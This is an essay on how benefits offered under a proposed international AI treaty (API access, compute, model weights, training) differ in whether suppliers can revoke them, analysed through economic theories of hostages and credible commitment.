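# Revocable access and irrevocable transfers as benefits of an AI treaty

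## What would an AI treaty give its members?

Most proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) offer states benefits in exchange for accepting limits on how they develop advanced AI or letting inspectors check what they are doing. These benefits could include the use of powerful models, computing time, training for engineers or money. A treaty benefit is something a state receives because it belongs to the agreement and complies with it. The supplier is the state, company or body that provides the benefit, and the recipient is the state that gets it.

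Treaty benefits differ in whether the supplier can withdraw them if the relationship breaks down. The supplier provides a revocable service continuously, through equipment or an institution it controls, so it can stop the service. An irrevocable transfer is a benefit the recipient can keep using after the relationship ends. Either may persuade a state to sign, but nobody has tested whether either makes a state comply with an AI treaty afterwards, because no treaty of this kind appears to be in force. So far there are only proposals, most of them written since 2023.

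### The bargain and its nuclear model

Several proposals take Atoms for Peace as their model. President Dwight Eisenhower gave that speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) recounts that he used the American lead in nuclear technology to offer its peaceful uses to the world while containing its dangers, and that the speech laid the foundation for the institutions that have tried to balance the two ever since. The best known of these is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to try to ensure that its own assistance serves no military purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same double mandate, and notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the IAEA.

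States may need an incentive even to reduce a danger they share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a collective action problem in which all states may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore them. Countries with small AI industries may also stay out for fear that the rules will keep those industries small. Benefits give states more reason to join and comply. In O'Keefe's version, they compensate members for regulating their own developers and for helping to prevent others from getting dangerous systems.

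How much a state gives up depends on where the treaty starts to restrict AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that most set a threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. (Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25.) Above the threshold, a developer would face audits and safety tests, and some proposals would let only an international laboratory go further. A state with AI ambitions gives up far more under a low threshold than under a high one, so it will presumably want more in return.

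The nuclear analogy has limits, as O'Keefe admits, because AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Withholding chips therefore hurts more ordinary users, but the wider range of uses also makes access to them a more valuable reward.

### What there is to share

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training is expensive. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the compute that went into GPT-4. But the weights are cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

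A developer that wants to keep control of a model can offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the user's software send requests over a network and receive answers while the weights stay on the supplier's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so members and non-members of a treaty get the same model.

Metered compute is time on someone else's AI chips, with the owner granting access and measuring use. The recipient can use it to train or run its own models. Know-how is the knowledge needed to build or run AI systems. Some of it is in papers and code, and some is in the heads of people who have done the work.

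Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into three kinds: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money.

Development resources include compute, skilled people, data and information about how to train models. States could pool their computing power, as European governments pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise chips and cloud services for developers in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in cloud computing because the supplier can ensure that access is "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn" as needs change. A treaty body could also pay for training centres and research grants, much as the IAEA supports technical projects on nuclear energy, but skilled people are harder to allocate because they can move. In 2022, reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there, so a recipient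 can lose this benefit even if no supplier withdraws it.

Access to AI systems can mean a finished application, an API or downloadable weights. Treaty members might simply get this access at a lower price. In January 2025 a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries.

A treaty could give its members money from AI companies' profits or from taxes on those profits. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Recipients could spend the money on whatever they need most, but the record of foreign aid gives some reason to doubt that it would arrive. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor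 countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

A treaty would probably have to offer these benefits as a package, because a country can do little with chips if it lacks engineers, or with training data if it lacks chips. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes restraint in the package, combining the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities with the redistribution of gains and the transfer of technology.

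### Proposals for a treaty or a joint laboratory

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would commit members to regulating their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), sharing its benefits widely, and coordinating export controls and other measures to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity to run them, training and cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

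Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further. They would prohibit advanced AI development everywhere except in one highly secure international laboratory, and share that laboratory's results among the signatories. They expect the early results to be scientific, perhaps new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. The consortium therefore could not take a treatment back from a signatory that later cheated. The plan would instead use export controls on AI chips to punish states that do not comply.

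*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI systems and distribute them. Membership and access to its technology could reward countries that regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use, though Ho and colleagues call this idea speculative. They also note that giving powerful general-purpose systems to a broad coalition may spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

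Belfield comes closest to choosing between a service and a transfer. Under Belfield's plan, the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models on a shared computing cluster. Users in the participating countries could access a model through a central API, which lowers the risk of theft and misuse. But governments and companies may want the weights themselves, and running the model in several countries would be more efficient and reduce delays. The partnership could therefore send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model and serve it in their own countries.

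Belfield compares this second arrangement to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, under monitoring to prevent diversion. But a reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries. A supplier of model weights lacks this control because running a model does not use up its weights.

### One violation, two outcomes

Suppose states A and B join a treaty and promise not to train models above an agreed threshold. The supplier gives A API access to its best model and gives B a copy of the weights. Ministries, hospitals and firms in both countries come to rely on the model, and for a few years the two benefits are worth about the same. Then inspectors discover that both governments have secretly trained a model above the threshold.

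If the supplier closes A's accounts, A's hospitals lose the model immediately, while B's hospitals are unaffected. The supplier can refuse to give B the next version, but B would lose nothing right away, though it may feel the lack of the new version in a year or two.

A benefit can persuade a state to join a treaty without giving it much reason to keep complying. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that badly designed sharing could let a state "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", giving compute and model weights as examples. Economists use the term "hostage" for the opposite case, where a party stands to lose something it values if it breaks its promise. A's position also has a drawback, because a supplier that can cut A off for a violation can also do so over an unrelated dispute.

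Each of the three kinds of benefit that Dennis and colleagues describe includes both revocable access and irrevocable transfers.

| Kind of benefit | As a revocable service | As an irrevocable transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Metered compute; a place in a joint laboratory | Training methods; skills that people have already learned |
| Access to systems | API access | A copy of the weights |
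| Financial proceeds | Yearly payments from a fund | A lump sum already paid |

A package may combine revocable access with irrevocable transfers. For example, a supplier that cannot take back a model's weights might still cut off the metered compute the recipient uses to run them. That threat works only if the recipient has no adequate chips of its own and no other seller.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) treats revocability as one of several design choices for a supplier of frontier AI, with the United States in mind. A supplier that shares API access and keeps the weights can cut the recipient off at any time. The supplier also chooses whether to share a general model or a narrow one, say for healthcare, and whether to share its newest model or one that is one to three generations old. It can filter the answers, monitor use in real time or hardly at all, and slow the model down.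 It can also add compute, data, algorithms or expertise, and decide how much to reveal about how it built the model.

These choices affect one another. For instance, a supplier might permanently transfer an old, narrow model but insist on being able to revoke access to a new, general one.

Justen also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. Ordinary benefits might be enough to win a modest promise, but they might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China could worry that the United States would later break the agreement, keep the technology and leave it with little in return. This is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on revocable services, because the states with the most to give up have the strongest reason to demand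 something they can keep, and they are also the states a supplier would most want to be able to penalise.

### What governments signed in 2026

No known agreement from 2026 adopts any of these designs. In January, Israel and Qatar, two unlikely partners, joined an American-led diplomatic framework on AI within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates this as a diplomatic breakthrough, but that is not the same as restraint in AI development.

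The closest thing to a global AI treaty is the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. No country had formally announced its membership before 29 signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026), and the rest include Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

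WAICO's declared purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". A report on the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions no limits on AI development, no inspections and no benefit that a member could forfeit. A second Xinhua report, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), presents the organisation as a step towards making AI an "international public good". In economics, nobody can be excluded from a public good. If WAICO took the phrase literally, it could not penalise members by withdrawing its benefits.

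American suppliers had little access to withdraw from some of WAICO's members. Dennis and colleagues list seven UN member states in which OpenAI offered neither ChatGPT nor its API in January 2025: Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Five of the seven have since signed the WAICO agreement.

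## What makes a benefit work as a hostage?

A court can order a builder who abandons a job to compensate the owner, but governments that break treaties seldom face anything similar. In *Efficient Breach of International Agreements*, Morrison (1994) sees little chance that anyone will force a state to pay damages, and argues that states making two-party agreements rely on economic hostages and collateral instead.

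The order in which the parties perform also matters. Morrison's example is an investment treaty under which a foreign firm builds a copper mine and the host government promises not to confiscate it. The firm performs first, and once the firm has invested, the government already has much of what it wanted from the bargain, so confiscation looks more attractive. A supplier that hands over model weights on the day a state joins an AI treaty puts itself in the same position as the mining firm.

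Neither party has this opportunity if both perform at the same time. Morrison takes this remedy from Kronman's *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (1985), which studies bargains between parties with no state above them. API access comes fairly close to simultaneous performance, since a supplier can provide a day's use of a model in return for a day's restraint. But a secret training run might go on for months before inspectors find it, and the recipient would have access all that time. The supplier therefore needs some reason to expect the recipient to keep its word even when cheating would not be caught right away.

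### Pledges in place of courts

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Although this right exposes a company to lawsuits, it also helps the company borrow money, because its promise to repay would be worth little if nobody could sue it.

In Schelling's more extreme case, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but cannot be sure that the victim will not go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is to give the victim something to lose by talking. The victim confesses to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, does such a thing in front of the kidnapper. In a footnote, Schelling adds that people in an earlier age exchanged hostages.

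*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) applied the idea to ordinary business. A manufacturer may have to buy machinery that is useful only for one customer's orders, and the customer may then cancel. The manufacturer could in theory sue, but *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) argues that courts handle complicated disputes badly and long contracts always leave gaps, so firms protect themselves with pledges and with investments that tie them to each other. States have even more reason to do this because they cannot count on a court.

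### A trust game with numbers

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses a simple game to show when a pledge is large enough. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honor that trust.

Suppose a supplier is considering sharing its best model with a recipient that promises not to train systems above the treaty's threshold. If the supplier refuses, both get 0, in arbitrary units. If it shares the model and the recipient keeps the promise, both get 5. If it shares the model and the recipient secretly trains such a system anyway, the recipient gets 8 and the supplier gets −4.

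The supplier can predict that a recipient with access would cheat, because cheating gives the recipient 8 and complying gives it 5. Sharing would then leave the supplier with −4, so it refuses and both get 0. Both would have had 5 if the supplier had shared and the recipient had complied.

Now suppose the recipient can first post a hostage, which it loses if it cheats and gets back otherwise.

| Outcome | Supplier | Recipient, no hostage | Recipient, hostage worth 2 | Recipient, hostage worth 4 |
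|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing, and the recipient complies | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sharing, and the recipient cheats | −4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A hostage worth 2 makes no difference, because the recipient still gets 6 from cheating and only 5 from complying. A hostage worth 4 reduces the payoff from cheating to 4, so the recipient complies and the supplier can safely share. Raub writes the condition as K > T − R, where K is what the hostage is worth to the trusted player, T is that player's payoff from cheating when there is no hostage, and R is the payoff from keeping the promise. Here the hostage must be worth more than 8 − 5 = 3.

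The recipient gains from this as well. It gets 5 instead of 0, so it would post the hostage voluntarily.

The game assumes that the supplier notices every violation. If it noticed only half of them, a recipient that maximizes its average payoff would cheat unless the hostage were worth more than 6.

### Binding, compensating and signalling

*Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub 2004) combines three functions of a hostage in one model. A hostage binds if the prospect of losing it makes cheating unattractive. It compensates if the victim of cheating receives something valuable. It signals if a party's willingness to post it reveals something others could not observe directly.

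Raub illustrates the difference with an employer who pays for an employee's training and worries that the employee will take the new skills to another firm. The employee could sign a contract to repay some of the cost if they leave early, which would bind the employee and compensate the employer. The employee could instead buy a house near work. Leaving would then be expensive because the employee would have to move again, but the employer would receive no compensation. The employer could still learn something from the purchase, because someone who expects a job offer from a distant city is less likely to buy. In Raub's model, a hostage works as a signal only if posting it is less of a burden for a reliable person than for an unreliable one.

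The threat of losing API access may bind a recipient, but cutting off access does not compensate the supplier for the harm, and the supplier also loses a customer. Relying on API access could in some cases signal that a government intends to comply. Building hospital software around a foreign model would be risky for a government that secretly planned to break the treaty, so a government that does this is perhaps less likely to be planning a violation. Accepting a free copy of the weights is not a signal, because governments would want one whether or not they planned to comply.

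The lack of compensation may be a serious weakness. Raub cites several experiments, starting with Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993), in which hostages that compensated the trusting player had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. In Raub's 2004 model, compensation becomes necessary when there is a high risk that things will go wrong even if the trusted player behaves well. It is hard to know how far this applies to governments, and money would be a poor remedy for a dangerous AI system that already exists. But a supplier might be more willing to share if it had some claim on the recipient's money.

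### Why the holder should not want the hostage

A hostage that compensates its holder can also give the holder a reason to break the agreement. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. The seller asks for a deposit in case the buyer backs out, but then has a reason to break the contract, keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son with the seller, the seller gains nothing by keeping him, and the buyer still has a strong reason to pay.

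The legal literature distinguishes hostages from collateral. Parisi (2017) defines a hostage as something valuable to the party that gives it but of little or no value to the party that holds it. Both parties value collateral, generally to the same degree. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her.

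But if the holder is honest, collateral is better. A numerical example based on Williamson's model of cancelled orders shows why. A manufacturer must spend $12 on special equipment before it knows whether a customer will confirm an order, and making the product costs another $20. The product may turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. Competition keeps the manufacturer's price just high enough to cover its costs on average.

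Without a pledge, the manufacturer has to charge $40 to cover cancellations. The customer cancels whenever the product turns out to be worth less than $40, even though making it would cost only $20. On average the customer gains $18.

Now suppose the customer agrees to pay the manufacturer $12 if it cancels. The price falls to $32, the customer takes the product whenever it is worth more than $20, and the customer's average gain rises to $20. But suppose the customer instead pledges a hostage worth $12 to itself and nothing to the manufacturer, so that its value is wasted whenever the customer cancels. The price then falls only to about $36, and the average gain is about $17, which is worse than making no pledge.

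Williamson gives three reasons for caution about using money as the pledge, although it would seem to be the best one. The manufacturer could provoke a cancellation, for instance by withholding information that the customer needs, and keep the money. It could claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. It could also use the gaps found in every contract to haggle over the terms.

A supplier holding a large cash deposit from a treaty member would profit from finding that the member had violated the treaty, so other members might doubt its findings. A supplier that closes an API account usually loses revenue, so it has less reason to make a false accusation, although it may still have political reasons to do so.

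The recipient will take this danger into account before it posts a hostage. Suppose that in the trust game, a recipient that keeps its promise may still lose its hostage because inspectors make a mistake or the supplier is dishonest. If the chance of this is 10%, the hostage has to be worth more than about 3.3 to make the recipient comply, and less than 50 for the recipient to agree to the deal. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth between 6 and 10. Above 62.5%, no hostage works, because any hostage large enough to prevent cheating is too large for the recipient to risk. Raub's fuller model likewise puts an upper limit on the hostage only when an honest player might lose it.

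### King Stephen and John Marshal's son

Friedman also describes a case in which taking a hostage failed. In the twelfth century, King Stephen was fighting Matilda, the daughter of Henry I, for the English crown. A minor baron named John Marshal was holding Newbury Castle for Matilda. Stephen attacked the castle without success at first, and John offered to surrender if no army came to relieve it within three days. Stephen agreed, but demanded John's second son, William, as a hostage.

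Stephen took his army elsewhere, and John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. Many years later, William governed England as regent for a nine-year-old king.

According to Friedman, Stephen overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father. In the trust game's terms, K was smaller than T − R. Parisi notes that this is a general problem, because some hostages have no market price and the holder has to guess their value to the giver. The giver also has a reason to mislead the holder. John may have loved his son and guessed that Stephen would not kill the boy.

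That guess would have been reasonable. Once John had broken his promise, Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William and, according to Friedman, had come to like the boy. John might have kept the bargain if Stephen had been known for carrying out threats even when he gained nothing by it. This problem doesn't arise in Raub's game, because a player who cheats automatically loses the hostage.

A holder who gains nothing from a hostage has no reason to seize it unjustly, but also has little reason to carry out the threat once deterrence has failed. With collateral, the lender gains by keeping the deposit, which makes the threat credible but also gives the borrower reason to worry that the lender will seize it unjustly.

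Schelling describes a similar weakness in foreign aid. A recipient may not take a threat to end all aid seriously, because carrying it out would be so painful for both sides. Schelling suggests a small reduction for each small misuse of funds, never large enough to leave the recipient helpless or cause a diplomatic break. The donor can carry out threats of this size, and after a few reductions the recipient will expect further ones. Stephen could not carry out his threat to kill William in small steps, but an AI supplier could do much the same as the donor by lowering a recipient's usage limits or delaying its access to a new model.

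### Has the recipient posted anything?

A hostage in the strict sense is something that belonged to the party pledging it, as William was John's son before Stephen took him. Future API access doesn't fit this definition because it belongs to the supplier. A supplier that closes an account is declining to provide more of its own service, and the recipient has not pledged anything it used to own.

The threat can still work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study a market in which customers cannot judge a product's quality before buying it, and no court will punish a seller that delivers something worse than it promised. Customers can only stop buying. Klein and Leffler assume that when a seller cheats one customer, every other customer hears about it and leaves too.

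Even this does not keep sellers honest in a perfectly competitive market, where the price only just covers the cost of a good product. An honest seller then earns no more than it could elsewhere, so losing its customers does it no harm. Klein and Leffler conclude that sellers stay honest only if the price includes a premium, and the premiums they expect to earn in future are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

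The condition depends on the interest rate, r, which measures how much less a player values future income than present income. A seller stays honest if one period of cheating would earn it less than (1 + r)/r times what it earns in an honest period. At an interest rate of 5%, this is 21 times. At 50% it is only three times, so an impatient seller is much harder to keep honest.

In an AI treaty, the recipient is in the seller's position, since it is the one that might cheat, and the supplier can stop dealing with it, as customers can with a seller. The price premium corresponds to whatever makes access under the treaty better than the alternatives. A treaty that offers members API access at the ordinary commercial price provides no premium if an expelled state can open a commercial account the next day.

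*Non-Legal Sanctions* (Panther 1998) surveys work that uses a broader term, "bond", which includes a valuable relationship that one party can take from the other. The bond is worth as much as the relationship adds over the next best alternative. By this definition, a recipient that depends on API access has posted a bond.

The narrower definition is still useful because the two kinds of loss change differently over time. A recipient's $1 billion deposit is still worth $1 billion after the recipient has trained a good model of its own, but by then the threat to close its API account would have lost much of its force.

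A recipient may also post a hostage without meaning to. Hospitals that adopt a foreign model have to connect it to their records, retrain staff and rewrite procedures, and some of what they spend on this is wasted if they have to switch. Panther gives such relationship-specific investment as a prime example of a hostage. Williamson's manufacturers prefer customers who have made such investments, because those customers are less likely to cancel. The supplier cannot take the investment for itself, so it has little to gain by destroying it, but it can exploit the recipient's dependence to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

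A cash deposit and a data centre that the recipient pays for in another state's territory are both pledges in the strict sense, because the recipient gives up control of something it owned. Williamson quotes a similar example from franchising, in which a company rents land to its franchisees on short leases. A franchisee who lets quality slip may have to leave, and can lose any investment in the site that it cannot recover elsewhere. The host of a data centre could likewise shut the owner out, and the owner would lose chips and buildings it had already paid for.

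However, both of these are closer to collateral than to an ideal hostage, because the holder can spend the deposit and a host government could run its own models on the confiscated chips. The recipient would therefore want protection against a false accusation, such as having a third party hold the money.

### Conditions for a treaty benefit

To keep its force as a penalty after a state has joined, a treaty benefit has to meet five conditions.

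- The recipient must value it. What matters is how much the government that decides whether to cheat would mind losing it. A model that mainly helps schoolchildren may be worth a great deal to the country and rather little to the ministry running a secret training project.
- The recipient must find it hard to replace. Economists call the best available substitute the outside option. A recipient that can switch to another country's model or to a good open-weight one loses only the difference between the two.
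- The supplier must be able to stop it, and others must be able to see that it has done so. In 1950, according to Schelling, the American agency running the Marshall Plan promised more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. But it had not fixed the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it kept its word, and the threat was implausible. An AI supplier would have the same problem if it threatened to reduce an allowance of computing time that it had never specified.
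- Stopping it must be cheap for the supplier. The obvious cost is lost revenue, but the supplier's own companies may also depend on customers in the recipient country, and its voters may object to cutting off hospitals. A recipient that knows this will expect the supplier to back down.
- The recipient must be safe from losing it arbitrarily. If it expects to lose access whatever it does, it has no reason to comply, and it may refuse to depend on the benefit in the first place.

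A copy of a model's weights fails the third condition, however valuable it is, because the supplier cannot take it back. A supplier can always cut off access to an API, but whether the API meets the other conditions depends on who the recipient is and what else it can get. The second and fifth conditions also conflict. The harder a benefit is to replace, the more a recipient has to fear from a supplier that might withdraw it unfairly, and the more reason it has to look for a substitute while it is still complying.

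## What does a state keep after access ends?

In the earlier example, state A lost its API access after breaking the treaty, while state B kept its copy of the weights. In practice the difference between them would be smaller, because A's programmers would still have the software they had written with the model's help, and B would need chips to run the weights. The size of the penalty depends on what a recipient keeps and how long that stays useful.

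The table compares seven benefits a treaty might offer. No supplier has withdrawn any of them under an AI treaty, so the last column contains rough estimates.

| Benefit | What stops on the day of withdrawal | What the recipient keeps | How fast the remainder loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | All use of the model, including custom versions stored with the supplier | Finished software, research results, saved answers | Software and results slowly; saved answers in a year or two |
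| Metered compute | New training runs and anything running on the rented chips | Any trained model the recipient has copied out | A year or two, compared with the newest models |
| Delivered chips | Repairs, spare parts, software updates, new orders | The chips | Over several years |
| Model weights | New versions and technical help | The whole model | A year or two against rivals; much more slowly in everyday use |
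| Training methods | News of later improvements | Everything the supplier has already explained | A few years, and the basics last longer |
| Trained researchers | Courses, visits, contact with the supplier's staff | The people, if they stay, and their skills | Slowly if they have large systems to work on, faster if not |
| A place in a joint research programme | Entry to the laboratory, its computers and its unpublished results | Whatever its scientists have learned or brought home | About as fast as methods and skills |

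### What an API account leaves behind

A recipient that loses its API account also loses anything it has built inside the supplier's system. For example, if a health ministry used the API to fine-tune a model (train it further on the ministry's own examples), the adapted weights are on the supplier's computers and the ministry keeps only its examples. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommends that developers consider interfaces of this kind because they allow more uses of a model while keeping access reversible.

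The recipient also keeps what the model has already produced. A hospital booking system that the model wrote keeps working after access ends, but a system that sends each patient's question to the model stops. The threat of withdrawal is therefore much stronger against a country that uses the model every day than against one that uses it for a few large projects. A government that planned to break the treaty could finish those projects first.

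Saved answers can also serve as training data. Dennis and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on artificial text, and that producing good artificial text takes a powerful model. A recipient with API access can use such a model while access lasts and store what it produces.

One use of this data is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. The large American suppliers forbid customers to build competing models this way, but the technique is common, and companies also use it on their own models.

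*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports a good test of how well distillation can transfer a model's abilities to a smaller one. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. One of these models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1. It solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's answers, and it solved only 47%.

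This was a favourable case, because DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its written reasoning, which suppliers often hide from customers, and because mathematics problems have answers that a developer can check. Imitation had worked less well in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), for which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mainly picked up its style. In tests they had improved very little, except on tasks that were common in the copied answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation.

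In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, about twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. But the count does not show how much the three companies' models improved, and all three already had capable models and engineers.

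A state in a similar position could probably keep a useful part of the capability it had through the API, at least for the tasks it had chosen to copy. A state without chips or engineers would have only a large file of answers. Neither would get the supplier's next model, and the distilled copy would improve only if the state that held it found another way to improve it.

### Turning computing time into a model

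Metered compute leaves more behind, because a recipient can use it to train a model and then take home a copy of the weights.

Suppose a supplier lets a recipient use 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and in practice reaches 40% of that, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they need about 58 days to perform 2 × 10^25, Belfield's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. If the supplier ends access on day 59, the recipient still has the model it trained.

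The threat is therefore strongest early in a training run, when the recipient has gained little from the computing time it has used, and weakest just after the run ends. A recipient cut off mid-run may not lose everything, since developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. If it has another cluster, it could continue from the last copy.

The supplier can at least estimate how much computing power a state used before its access ended. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers already collect much of the information this requires. From billing records and basic data about hardware use, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and calculate how much compute the training has used. It cannot check which data the customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data. A treaty body could therefore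 know roughly how large a model an expelled member had trained, but would know much less about what the model could do.

Heim and colleagues also propose that providers restrict access for customers that break the rules. In the example, this would prevent the recipient from using the supplier's chips to train a successor or run the finished model.

### How chips and weights age

Delivered chips keep working after the supplier withdraws, unless they have a built-in lock. The recipient loses repairs, spare parts, software updates and the chance to buy more chips.

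Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some idea of how fast chips fail. It describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip and Meta could not have replaced any, it would have lost about 9% of the remaining chips each year and had about 62% of the original number after five years. The real loss would probably be smaller, since some faults go away after a restart and engineers can take parts from broken machines.

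A loss of this size would matter to a country planning for the next decade but would hardly affect a government's decision about whether to cheat this year. The lack of software updates could matter sooner if new models needed features that the old software lacked. The recipient would also fall behind countries that could buy newer, faster chips.

A file of model weights does not wear out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button", and the same is true of weights that a supplier sends to a single government. Legal conditions offer little protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but the paper notes reports that Chinese military researchers used them anyway. A treaty could require an expelled member to delete its copy, but the other members would have to trust a government that had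 just broken the treaty to do so.

The recipient can also improve the model by fine-tuning it, so for a while the copy may become more useful than it was when it arrived.

A state that keeps a model's weights still needs chips to run it. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.6 terabytes, so holding one copy takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A ministry could easily hide 20 chips, but a service for every hospital in the country would need far more. If the supplier cut off metered compute to punish the state, it would probably hurt the hospitals well before it hurt a secret government project.

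Whether old weights lose value depends on what the recipient uses them for. A model that can read X-rays will read them just as well in five years. But an army or a software company cares how its model compares with its rivals' models, and that can change within months. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025 at least five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main website for open models, were less than a year old, which suggests that users switch to newer models quickly when they can.

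### Knowledge that people carry

A supplier cannot take back training methods it has explained or skills it has taught. They lose their value only if they become outdated or people forget them.

People can forget how to design nuclear weapons, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a well-known study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The study, which draws on interviews with weapons designers, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or drawings, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and from working with others. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. The designers had computer programs that simulated explosions, but the programs simplified the physics, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust the results. They developed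 that judgement over years of comparing calculations with tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, took about three years. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from a spy, but still needed four years from August 1945 to its first test. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos until the United States ended the cooperation, but Britain still took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its test in October 1952. If written instructions were enough, both countries should have been faster than the Americans. But both also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, with smaller economies than America's, so a lack of know-how cannot explain the whole delay.

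MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. If all the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of the knowledge.

An experiment at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore in the 1960s suggests that this might not take long. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Nobody built it, though, and much of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns making a design work in practice.

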